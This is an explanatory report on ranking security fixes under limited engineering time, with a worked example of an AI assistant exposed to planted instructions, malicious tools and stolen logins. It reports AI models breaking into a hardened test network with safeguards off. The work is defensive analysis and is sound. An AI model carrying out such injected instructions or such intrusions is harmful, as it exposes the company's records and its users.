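Several large American organisations had outages within six days in November 2026. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI was exposing, according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also attributed recent banking glitches to real-time security patching, as Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reported. The causes given for individual outages are more varied:

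| Organisation | Began | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | A defect in a July fix to gateway servers, a surge of traffic and reduced capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Network equipment work that flooded the system with data |
| Workday | 13 November | A backup site that wrote to live databases |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug |
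| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Patches for flaws in PHP |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collected these cases and three others whose causes were not public. As of 18 November, Hochstein had found explicit reports of vulnerability patching only in the NSA's case. The evidence there is good, since the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the patching had "caused some of these systems to not come back up". The disruption lasted three days, and the flaws dated from October, when CISA gave civilian agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

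A fix can cause problems that appear only months later, as in Microsoft's outage. The defect had been in place for about four months before heavy traffic exposed it, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. Microsoft had load-tested the servers, but partly on weaker hardware, and the tests missed the defect. Hanson does not describe the July change as a security patch, so the outage is better evidence about fixes in general than about the rush to close AI-discovered flaws.

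Some experts find the official explanation plausible, but others say there is too little evidence for it. Vasant Dhar of New York University complained that "no one has fully explained anything", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that the head of research at the outage tracker Downdetector saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend in outages. No federal agency has published an account of the outages as a group.

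The NSA's three-day outage is enough reason to include outages in the cost of a patch. But a team can't use it to estimate the probability of an outage, because nobody has published how many similar patches caused no trouble. A company's own record of failed updates is a better starting point for that estimate.

### Hiring help

*Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the bank's 1,000 contractors joined about 3,000 of its own technical staff. Moynihan feared that without them the bank could not deal quickly with everything Anthropic's model had found, according to *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (CBINEWS, 2026). He put the cost at more than $200 million, but that includes work on money-laundering controls. He did not say how much went to patching, so the cost per flaw cannot be calculated from his figure.

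Hiring adds engineering time, but the company still has to rank fixes. New staff need training, and some fixes require the few people who know a system well. If the company's outbound block needs its one network specialist, that person's time is the limit, and the company should compare fixes by how many weeks of the specialist's time they take.

### Are flaws that involve a language model harder to repair?

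Most estimates of repair time come from ordinary software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model's output or decisions with 75 ordinary flaws in software built around such models. The researchers tried to repair all of them with 20 combinations of AI repair tool and model. A repair counted as successful only if it stopped every test attack and left the software's normal functions working.

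On average, the tools repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involved a model and 36.6% of the others. The median patch by human developers changed 43 lines of code for a flaw that involved a model and 14 for an ordinary one. Patch length is the closest the study comes to measuring engineering time, but longer patches do not always take longer to write.

The researchers found no clear difference in computing cost per successful repair, though the tools generally needed more steps. The gap in success rates was also small for some of the strongest combinations of tool and model. For example, OpenHands running GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 54% of the flaws that involved a model and 56% of the others. Newer models may have narrowed the average gap since.

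Between 11% and 25% of each AI tool's failed repairs blocked the attack but broke something legitimate. In one case, an attacker could get a model that wrote database queries to create files with a command called ATTACH. An AI tool tried to fix this by rejecting queries that contained dangerous words, but this also rejected harmless queries containing a name such as "attach". The developers instead set the database to refuse the action itself. A team that tests only whether the attack still works would count such failed repairs as successes and miss the problems they cause users.

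### Seeing the whole trade-off

A company without a fixed budget may want to know how much more damage it could prevent with more engineering time. Dewri and colleagues recommend calculating the cost of many sets of fixes and the damage that would remain after each, then discarding any set if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The sets that are left form a trade-off curve, called a *Pareto front*.

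Nine of the 64 sets in the worked example survive:

| Engineer-weeks | Fixes | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.09 |
| 2 | Input filter | 0.065 |
| 4 | Input filter, staff login | 0.049 |
| 6 | Outbound block | 0.034 |
| 8 | Outbound block, staff login | 0.018 |
| 10 | Outbound block, staff login, input filter | 0.013 |
| 13 | The above and tool review | 0.010 |
| 17 | The above and record permissions | 0.007 |
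| 25 | All six | 0.0045 |

The first eight weeks of work remove 80% of the risk, while the last eight, all spent on the model's refusal, remove less than 3%. Asking for two more weeks is therefore reasonable after six weeks but much harder to justify after ten.

Dewri and colleagues tested the approach on an invented network of four machines with 19 possible fixes, which can be combined into about half a million sets. They used a *genetic algorithm*, a search that keeps the best sets in each round and combines them to make new ones. They also tried the common shortcut of adding cost and damage into one score, but equal weights did not produce a balanced plan, and the result was sensitive to the exact weights. With the curve, they did not have to weight cost against damage, but they still had to weight the five kinds of cost against one another.

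They then looked for sets that would leave no more damage if any one fix failed. Apart from doing nothing, none of the sets on the original curve passed. The sets that did pass cost more for the same protection:

| Cost score | Remaining damage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 22.8 |
| 12 | 13.5 |
| 21 | 10.5 |
| 26 | 0 |

The researchers favour the set with a cost of 12, because removing the remaining damage would more than double the cost. The scores are invented and have no units, so only the method applies to other systems.

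The company's best eight-week set, the outbound block and login, is fragile in this sense. If the outbound block did not work, the risk would be 0.074 instead of 0.018. With the filter, login and tool review, the worst single failure would leave a risk of 0.059. That is a reason to test the outbound block early, but not necessarily to choose the other set. If each fix had a 20% chance of achieving nothing, the outbound block and login would still leave less risk on average, 0.032 against 0.045.

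### An upper limit on spending

In a 2002 model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, a company should never spend more in total on protecting something than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the spending.

The 37% comes from an assumption about how well money works. Suppose the expected loss is *V* and each extra dollar reduces the remaining risk by the same small proportion, *a*. After spending *z*, the company's total cost is:

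- *V* × *e*^(−*az*) + *z*

Total cost is lowest when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar, which happens at *z* = ln(*aV*) ÷ *a*. The best spending is therefore a fraction ln(*aV*) ÷ (*aV*) of the expected loss, which is at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, for any value of *a*. The fraction is small when protection is very cheap, because a little is enough, and when it is very expensive, because most of it is not worth buying.

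In the worked example, the best spending is above the limit. Suppose a leak would cost $1 million, an engineer-week costs $5,000, and the risk of 0.09 is for one year. The expected loss is then $90,000, so the limit is about $33,000. But the outbound block and login together cost $40,000 and remove $72,000 of expected loss. Adding the remaining $18,000 of expected loss brings the total to $58,000, the lowest of any set. The best spending is therefore 44% of the expected loss.

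The 37% limit fails here because the company can only buy whole fixes, and the outbound block gives no benefit until the company has paid for all of it. The limit can also fail when returns are smooth. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that spending up to 50% can be right under Gordon and Loeb's general conditions, and that slightly looser conditions allow almost 100%. The 37% figure holds for the particular formulas Gordon and Loeb studied and some similar ones.

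The model also includes only the company's own loss over a single period. It gives the same weight to a small chance of ruin as to a frequent small loss with the same average. If the leak would do another $1 million of harm to customers, including that harm would double the value of every fix. Adding the input filter to the best set would then remove $10,000 of harm for $10,000 of work, so it would break even.

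## What changes when the attacker can switch routes?

The total risk of 0.09 in the worked example assumes that attackers try each route once. Attackers who study the company first would choose the route most likely to succeed, and if the company strengthened it, they would switch to the next best. The risk from one such attempt is the largest of the three route risks instead of their sum. It starts at 0.05, the figure for the planted instruction, which is below 0.09 only because it counts one attempt instead of three.

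When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, card fraud in shops declined, but criminals switched to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card. Böhme and Moore (2010) write that the banks had expected the decline but not how quickly the fraudsters would adapt.

### Fixes that need a partner

The last two columns compare the two ways of measuring risk:

| Fixes | Planted instruction | Malicious tool | Stolen login | Sum | Largest |
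|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Staff login | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.074 | 0.05 |
| Input filter | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Input filter, staff login | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| Outbound block | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.02 |
| Outbound block, input filter | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.02 |
| Outbound block, staff login | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.01 |

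After the filter fix, the planted instruction is still the attacker's best route, so adding the login fix doesn't change the risk. After the outbound fix, the stolen login becomes the best route, so adding the login fix halves the risk to 0.01, while adding the filter fix doesn't change it.

The login fix is therefore worth nothing by itself and 0.01 once the outbound fix is in place. This violates diminishing returns, so a team that chooses the best fix at each step is no longer guaranteed to do reasonably well.

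A team can even get stuck when no single fix lowers the largest risk. Suppose the company spends ten weeks on the input filter and the model refusal. The risk from the planted instruction falls to 0.0125, and the other two routes tie for the largest risk at 0.02. None of the four remaining fixes lowers both, so each appears worthless, although the outbound block and the staff login together would reduce the largest risk to 0.004. The company can avoid this by comparing pairs of fixes or by using the sum to break ties. With the sum, it would choose the outbound block and then the login.

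With eight weeks available, the outbound block and staff login are the best set of fixes by either measure. If the team does the three quick fixes (filter, login and tool review) instead, the largest remaining risk is 0.025, two and a half times as high. Order matters more than before because the login fix has no effect until the outbound block is ready. Doing the outbound block first results in 0.34 risk-weeks over the eight weeks, compared with 0.40 if the login fix comes first.

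### When the defender moves first

Economists call this kind of contest a *Stackelberg game*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets where one firm commits to a plan and a rival then responds. The company chooses its fixes, and the attackers look at the result and choose a route. The company should therefore judge every affordable set of fixes, *A*, by the attackers' best response to it:

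- Choose *A* to minimise the largest value of *pᵣ*(*A*), where *pᵣ*(*A*) is the chance of a leak by route *r* after those fixes.

Attackers can also decide not to attack. Suppose the records are worth $60,000 to them and an attempt costs $1,000. An attempt is profitable if its chance of success is above 1,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 1.7%. The outbound block alone leaves a route with a 2% chance, so the attacks continue. Adding the login fix lowers the best chance to 1%, and attackers who care only about profit give up. The login fix therefore removes all of the remaining risk from these attackers, even though it only halves their chance of success.

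The company's best level of spending can therefore jump when a small change in the numbers makes deterrence possible. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) analyses a model in which both sides decide how much to invest, and the defender's best decision changes abruptly at certain levels of initial vulnerability. The defender should also generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends, because that model leaves out the attacker's choices.

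Choosing at random which route to inspect can also help. Leaving aside the planted instruction, suppose an analyst can watch either new add-ons or staff logins each day, and stops every attack on the route she watches. If she always watches the add-ons, attackers use stolen logins and succeed 2% of the time. If she tosses a coin each morning to decide, attacks on either route succeed only 1% of the time, even if the attackers know about the coin. A company can switch its inspections between routes each day, but it can't do that with a fix that takes six weeks to build.

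### Inspections guided by an attack graph

A model called Cut-the-Rope applies the same idea to a whole attack graph. The attacker is already somewhere inside the system and moves towards the target at an uneven pace, while the defender inspects one point at a time. The defender chooses how often to inspect each point to minimise the highest chance, across all paths and starting points, that an inspection misses the attacker.

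Someone has to draw the graph first, which can take experts hours or days. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had language models build it from the logs of AI hacking agents. Their program then solves the game and gives the agents a short summary as advice. Because the logs contain no probabilities, the program rates each path by effort, including the amount of text the model processed and what that cost.

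In contests where each team attacked the other's system while protecting its own, a team whose attacking and defending agents shared one graph of the advice won 52.4% of its matches and lost 28.6% against a team without the advice. It won 55% and lost 15% against a team whose two agents had separate advice.

These scores combine attack and defence, so they do not show how much the advice helped the defending agents. The percentages are also consistent with as few as 21 matches for the first result and 20 for the second. If the first came from 21 matches, with 11 wins and 6 losses, it could easily be luck. The graphs also contained only 70% to 90% of the points that experts had marked, so attackers who switch routes might find one that runs through a point the graphs missed.

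### Waiting to see where attacks come

So far the defender has known which route is weakest. In Böhme and Moore's *iterated weakest link* model, the defender can only estimate what each attack costs, while the attacker knows the true costs. In each round, the defender decides which threats to protect against, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. A successful attack therefore shows the defender where the weakest link was.

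In their example, an asset worth $1 million faces 25 threats. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000 and so on, and loses $25,000 in each attack. The table compares a defender who must choose all the defences at the start with one who can add more later:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, single decision | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, can add later | Rounds with an attack |
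|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, eleven defences are enough, because the next attack would cost $26,000 to carry out. With a little uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to buy defences buys one extra as insurance. A defender who can wait buys two fewer and suffers more attacks, but earns a 52.8% return on security spending instead of 31.2%, because less of the money goes to defences that nobody would have tested. When uncertainty is high, the defender with one chance gives up, while the one who can wait still protects against the most obvious threats.

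Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible spending. That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the loss, which in their example is only 2.5% of the asset's value. Suppose the company with the AI assistant knows that one of two routes is weak, but not which, and that securing each would cost $10,000. Securing both costs $20,000. Waiting for a leak and then securing the weak one costs $10,000 plus the damage from the leak, so waiting is worthwhile only if that damage is below $10,000. If the leak does $1 million in damage, waiting costs $1.01 million, far more than securing both routes at the start.

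Waiting also requires the company to notice the attack, and the model leaves out harm to anyone else, as Böhme and Moore acknowledge. The company can often learn the same thing more cheaply from failed attacks or hired testers. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to the period before a product is released, treating careful engineering as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and raise the attacker's costs.

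### Attackers who don't know the weakest route

Many attackers know little about their targets. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Many of these attacks use ready-made hacking software with cheap AI models. The attackers seem to be searching for organisations that neglect the basics rather than carefully studying one company's defences.

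If such attackers try every route once, the sum is the right measure. If they choose one at random, the risk per attempt is a third of the sum, which ranks the fixes in the same order. Most companies probably face a mixture. If a share *q* of attempts come from attackers who know the best route and the rest choose at random, the risk per attempt is:

- *q* × largest + (1 − *q*) × sum ÷ 3

At the start, this is 0.03 if nobody knows the best route, 0.04 if half do and 0.05 if everybody does. The company doesn't need to estimate *q* to plan its eight weeks, because the outbound block and staff login give the lowest sum and the lowest maximum.

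With 18 weeks, the choice is harder because the plan with the lowest sum doesn't have the lowest maximum. Making every fix except the model refusal gives the lowest sum, 0.007, with a maximum of 0.005. Including the model refusal but leaving out the tool review and record permissions gives the lowest maximum, 0.004, with a sum of 0.0105. The second plan is better only if more than about 54% of attempts come from attackers who know the best route.

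*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* argues that people often underestimate how much the right security strategy depends on such assumptions. It compares several games, including a "total effort" game, which resembles the sum, and a "weakest link" game, which resembles the maximum.

### Which stages AI makes cheaper

An attacker's best route also depends on how much skill, time and money each step takes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger from advanced AI in cybersecurity is a sharp drop in the resources needed for steps that used to require rare skills or months of work. The Google DeepMind team proposes tracking these resources across a "basket" of typical attacks, the way economists track inflation.

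The researchers examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They divided each chain into stages, from researching the target to stealing or damaging data. They then used records of past breaches and experts' estimates to identify bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most resources, and tested whether an AI model could do the work there. The results should show defenders where AI will save attackers the most resources.

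The cost estimates are the least certain part, and the researchers call them subjective and dependent on context. The 12,000 cases show where attackers tried to use AI, including for simple research on published flaws, but not how much time or money it saved them.

The model scores are now history. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model at the time, solved 11 of 50 challenges, and the researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. The security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, supplied those challenges and has since tested much stronger models, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes:

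| Skill | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws | 6% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 40% | 51% | 52% |

The 2025 and 2026 challenges were different, so the rows show only a rough trend. A company relying on the 2025 scores would have expected exploitation to hold attackers back much more than evasion, but by late 2026 evasion was the bigger obstacle. The method is still useful, but a team has to repeat the tests as new models appear. The recent scores suggest that monitoring has kept more of its value than defences that depend on exploits being hard to write, although a model that evades detection half the time is still hard to catch.

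### Breaking into a hardened network for $168

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whole attacks instead of separate skills. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. These were the results, with the times and costs from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

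| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If an engineer-week costs $5,000, $168 pays for less than an hour and a half of an engineer's time.

Several conditions helped the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI describes the result as a lower bound on the models' abilities.

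The $168 is therefore a good estimate of the computing cost of moving through a hardened network from a foothold when nobody is responding. It excludes the cost of getting that foothold or avoiding a security team. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, since the setup error gave the models a head start.

Attackers who use OpenAI's public service also have to get past its safeguards. But they can instead run open models on their own computers, which the developer can't control. In an earlier AISI test on an easier network, open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones and cost far less to run, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If the same lag applied to Zero Energy, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

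### When an expensive step becomes cheap

Suppose the staff login checks in the worked example fail only 5% of the time because a convincing fake message takes hours of research on each employee, and few attackers bother. AI then makes that research almost effortless, and the failure chance rises to 20%. The stolen-login route goes from 0.02 to 0.08, making it the most dangerous of the three. Assume the login fix still lowers the failure chance to 1%, because it replaces passwords with physical security keys, which don't work on a fake login page, however convincing it is.

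| Fix | Sum: removed before | Sum: removed after | Largest: removed before | Largest: removed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound block | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Input filter | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Model refusal | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Staff login | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Record permissions | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Tool review | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker can switch routes, the login fix moves from fourth place to first when fixes are ranked by the sum. The outbound block was the best first fix by the maximum, but now it doesn't lower the maximum on its own. The best set of fixes for eight weeks is still the outbound block and the login fix, but the login fix should now come first. That order gives 0.744 risk-weeks by the sum, compared with 1.088 for the reverse order.

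Cheaper attacks also weaken deterrence. If an attempt on the company costs $100 instead of $1,000, it is profitable whenever its chance of success is above about 0.17%. Even after all six fixes, the best route has a 0.25% chance of success, so attackers have a reason to return. They can also try more often, since a $10,000 budget now buys 100 attempts instead of 10.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit at scale. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials said at the time that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later the agency announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks, though these exploited familiar weaknesses.

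A team can prepare by writing down why it considers each step difficult. A missing network connection stops even an attacker with unlimited patience, but a complicated system or an obscure flaw may only take longer to get past. If a step is difficult only because it takes time or skill, the team can recalculate the ranking with a much higher chance that the attacker gets through and see whether a different fix ranks first.

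## How far can a ranking be trusted when its numbers are guesses?

A real team will have measured the chances of a few failures and guessed the rest. Many teams avoid numbers and rate each risk as low, medium or high, but those ratings are guesses too, and combining them can introduce new errors.

### Low, medium and high

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. Suppose the company uses a two-by-two matrix, where likelihood is high if the chance is 50% or more per year, and severity is high if the loss is $500,000 or more. A risk is rated "high" if both are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

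- Risk A is a 45% chance of losing $450,000, an expected loss of $202,500. The matrix rates it low.
- Risk B is a 60% chance of losing $50,000, an expected loss of $30,000. The matrix rates it medium.

The company would deal with B first, although A is almost seven times as large. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such errors follow from the mathematics of the method. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%.

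The worst case arises when severe harms are rarer than mild ones, which is common because organisations work hardest to prevent their most serious accidents. Suppose the chance of each risk and its loss in millions of dollars always add up to 0.75. Every risk that the matrix rates low then has an expected loss above $125,000, while every risk it rates medium has an expected loss of $125,000 or less. The matrix is therefore wrong whenever it ranks one risk above another, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

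Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but every infection that the matrix rated medium was a larger risk than every one it rated low. The matrix put risks in the wrong order only after they added invented cases that fitted the same trend. It did lose detail, however, because its "low" category contained risks that differed a thousandfold.

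Replacing the words with scores from 1 to 5 and multiplying them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each step on both scales is a tenfold increase, with likelihood running from 0.01% to 100% and loss from $1,000 to $10 million. A 0.01% chance of losing $10 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 scores 3 × 2 = 6. The expected losses are $1,000 and $100, so the smaller risk gets the higher score. Adding the scores would give the right order here, but only because every step is tenfold, and most scales have no stated step size.

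### Different people, different scores

A ranking also depends on who does the scoring. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four weaknesses each. One was a flaw that lets an attacker store harmful code on a web page, where it runs when someone visits. Under the official guidance, visiting the page counts as an action by the victim, but only 58% scored it that way.

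One such answer can change a flaw's priority. The flaw in the company's upload page scored 7.5 on the assumption that the victim does nothing. If an analyst decided that the victim had to act, the score would be 6.5, and a team that patches only flaws scoring 7 or higher would not fix it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed, even though the descriptions were the same. The researchers had picked difficult cases, though, including two that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but 30% of the participants had never read them.

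Organisations also score the same flaw differently. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the scores in the US government's National Vulnerability Database with those from the companies and other bodies that issue CVEs. The scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws, or 61%. Some of these differences are legitimate. For example, a company that sells a version of Linux with extra protections switched on may correctly rate a flaw lower than the database does. Others arise because the description of the flaw is short and the scorer has to guess. For one flaw, the four published ratings put the access an attacker needs at "none" or "low", but two analysts who had carried out the attack put it at "high".

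Agreement has improved since early 2025. Before then, 48% of the issuing bodies typically differed from the database on at least one answer per flaw, compared with 16% afterwards. This measure counts a flaw that only the issuing body scored as an agreement, so it would also improve if the database scored fewer flaws.

Switching to a different scoring system changes the ranking even more. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* sorted flaws into levels by CVSS and found almost no agreement beyond chance with the levels from EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's exploitability index. This is partly because the systems measure different things.

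The best results for consistency come from coarse categories. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used AIVSS, OWASP's score for AI agents, to rate threats to a payment system in which AI agents shop for people. Eight other raters then answered the same questions about a sample of 25 threats, and their answers produced the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. The raters had practised on two examples and were given fixed details for each deployment. Only eight of all 48 threats reached the "high" band, so many of the threats probably shared a band, which makes agreement easier. Agreement was still good after correcting for chance, at 0.80, but with a wide margin of error (0.52 to 0.98).

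People can easily agree on wide bands because different estimates fall into the same band, but this also makes the bands poor at separating fixes. The planted instruction's unchanging AIVSS score is an example.

### What coarse scales are good for

Supporters of risk matrices value them for their speed. Julian Talbot (2018) lists Cox's objections in full but still finds matrices can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Vatanpour and colleagues add that a matrix can prompt discussion of which risks are high and which are low, and recommend using it to inform decisions but not to drive them. If two engineers score the same weakness 2 and 5, they may discover that one knows about a safeguard the other doesn't.

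Crude scores that add up a few factors can beat expert intuition if someone has checked their predictions against what happened (Eight to Late, *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, 2009). Teams seldom check a matrix this way. A matrix is still a reasonable way to reduce 200 weaknesses to the 20 that deserve a closer look, as long as somebody also checks the rare but ruinous risks that it tends to rate too low. Like AIVSS, it is a poor way to choose between two fixes.

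### Numbers from experts

The alternative is to ask experts for numbers and keep track of how unsure they are. The most detailed public attempt for AI and cyberattacks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published models of nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies four factors:

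- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each makes per year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps, such as getting in, running malicious code and spreading to other machines. Each step's chance assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step, so the steps don't need to be independent.

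The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate the estimates of five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible results.

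The researchers combined the answers using a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible losses, which shows how much the experts' uncertainty affects the total.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human ones on average for probabilities, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together enlarges these gaps, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

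None of the four factors accounted for most of AI's effect across the nine scenarios. The summary lists three attack steps where AI helps most: getting into the system, running malicious code, and doing the final damage, such as encrypting files. The detailed results add spreading to other machines and gaining higher privileges. But the pattern varied, and in some scenarios AI appeared to reduce the chance of getting in.

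In two scenarios, AI available in late 2025 seemed to reduce the total risk. Part of that reduction is probably an artefact. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Cutting off a long tail of very high values lowers the average, even if the best guess stays the same.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they consider the models useful for relative comparisons, such as setting priorities. Their caution is clearly right for the eight scenarios without human estimates, and the AI systems in the study are now more than a year old. The models also leave out how defenders would respond. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) raises a deeper objection to borrowing such methods from engineering,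 because intelligent attackers, unlike failing equipment, can research their options before choosing one.

Some errors cancel out when the numbers are used only to compare fixes, which strengthens the argument for using them that way. If the company in the worked example has underestimated the number of attempts on all three routes by a factor of ten, every fix removes ten times as much risk as the company thought, and the ranking stays the same. Errors in the least certain figures in SaferAI's models therefore don't affect the ranking when they apply equally to every route, but they can change it when they apply to only one, for example if planted instructions are ten times as common as the company believes and stolen logins are not.

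According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), a model of this kind can also reveal which estimate most needs further testing and which step holds an attack back, where a safeguard may do the most good. Putting numbers on predictions also makes disagreements specific. Two experts who both expect AI to raise losses "significantly" may have very different figures in mind, and nobody can prove either of them wrong, whereas a prediction that losses will rise tenfold can be checked against later records.

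### Testing the worked example

The company can check how much its ranking depends on a guess by changing the guess and recalculating. Suppose a malicious tool passes the review 20% of the time instead of 4%, and the fix still cuts that rate by three quarters, to 5%. The risk from the malicious-tool route then rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and the total risk from 0.09 to 0.17.

| Fix | Risk removed per week, original estimate | Risk removed per week, new estimate |
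|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Outbound block | 0.0093 | 0.020 |
| Staff login | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Tool review | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Record permissions | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Model refusal | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |

If the malicious-tool route is more dangerous than estimated, the tool review moves from fourth place to first. But the best set of fixes for eight weeks is still the outbound block and staff login, which leave a risk of 0.034, compared with 0.054 for the three quick fixes, which include the tool review. The outbound block also protects against malicious tools, so it becomes more valuable too.

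A set of fixes can thus be stable when their order is not. The order can change whenever two estimates are close, but the set changes only if a different combination becomes better overall. The company can repeat the test for each control, assuming that each fix still cuts the failure chance by the same share:

| Control | Estimated failure chance now | Outbound block and staff login stay the best set if it is |
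|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.5 | Anything |
| Tool review | 0.04 | Anything |
| Model refusal | 0.2 | Below 0.64 |
| Outbound block | 0.5 | Above 0.05 |
| Staff login | 0.05 | Between 0.016 and 0.52 |
| Record permissions | 0.4 | Above 0.125 |

Any one of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the choice. The guesses about what the fixes will achieve have less room for error. The three quick fixes would be the better choice if the improved outbound block still missed more than 21% of attacks, instead of the expected 10%, or if the improved input filter missed less than 9%, instead of the expected 25%.

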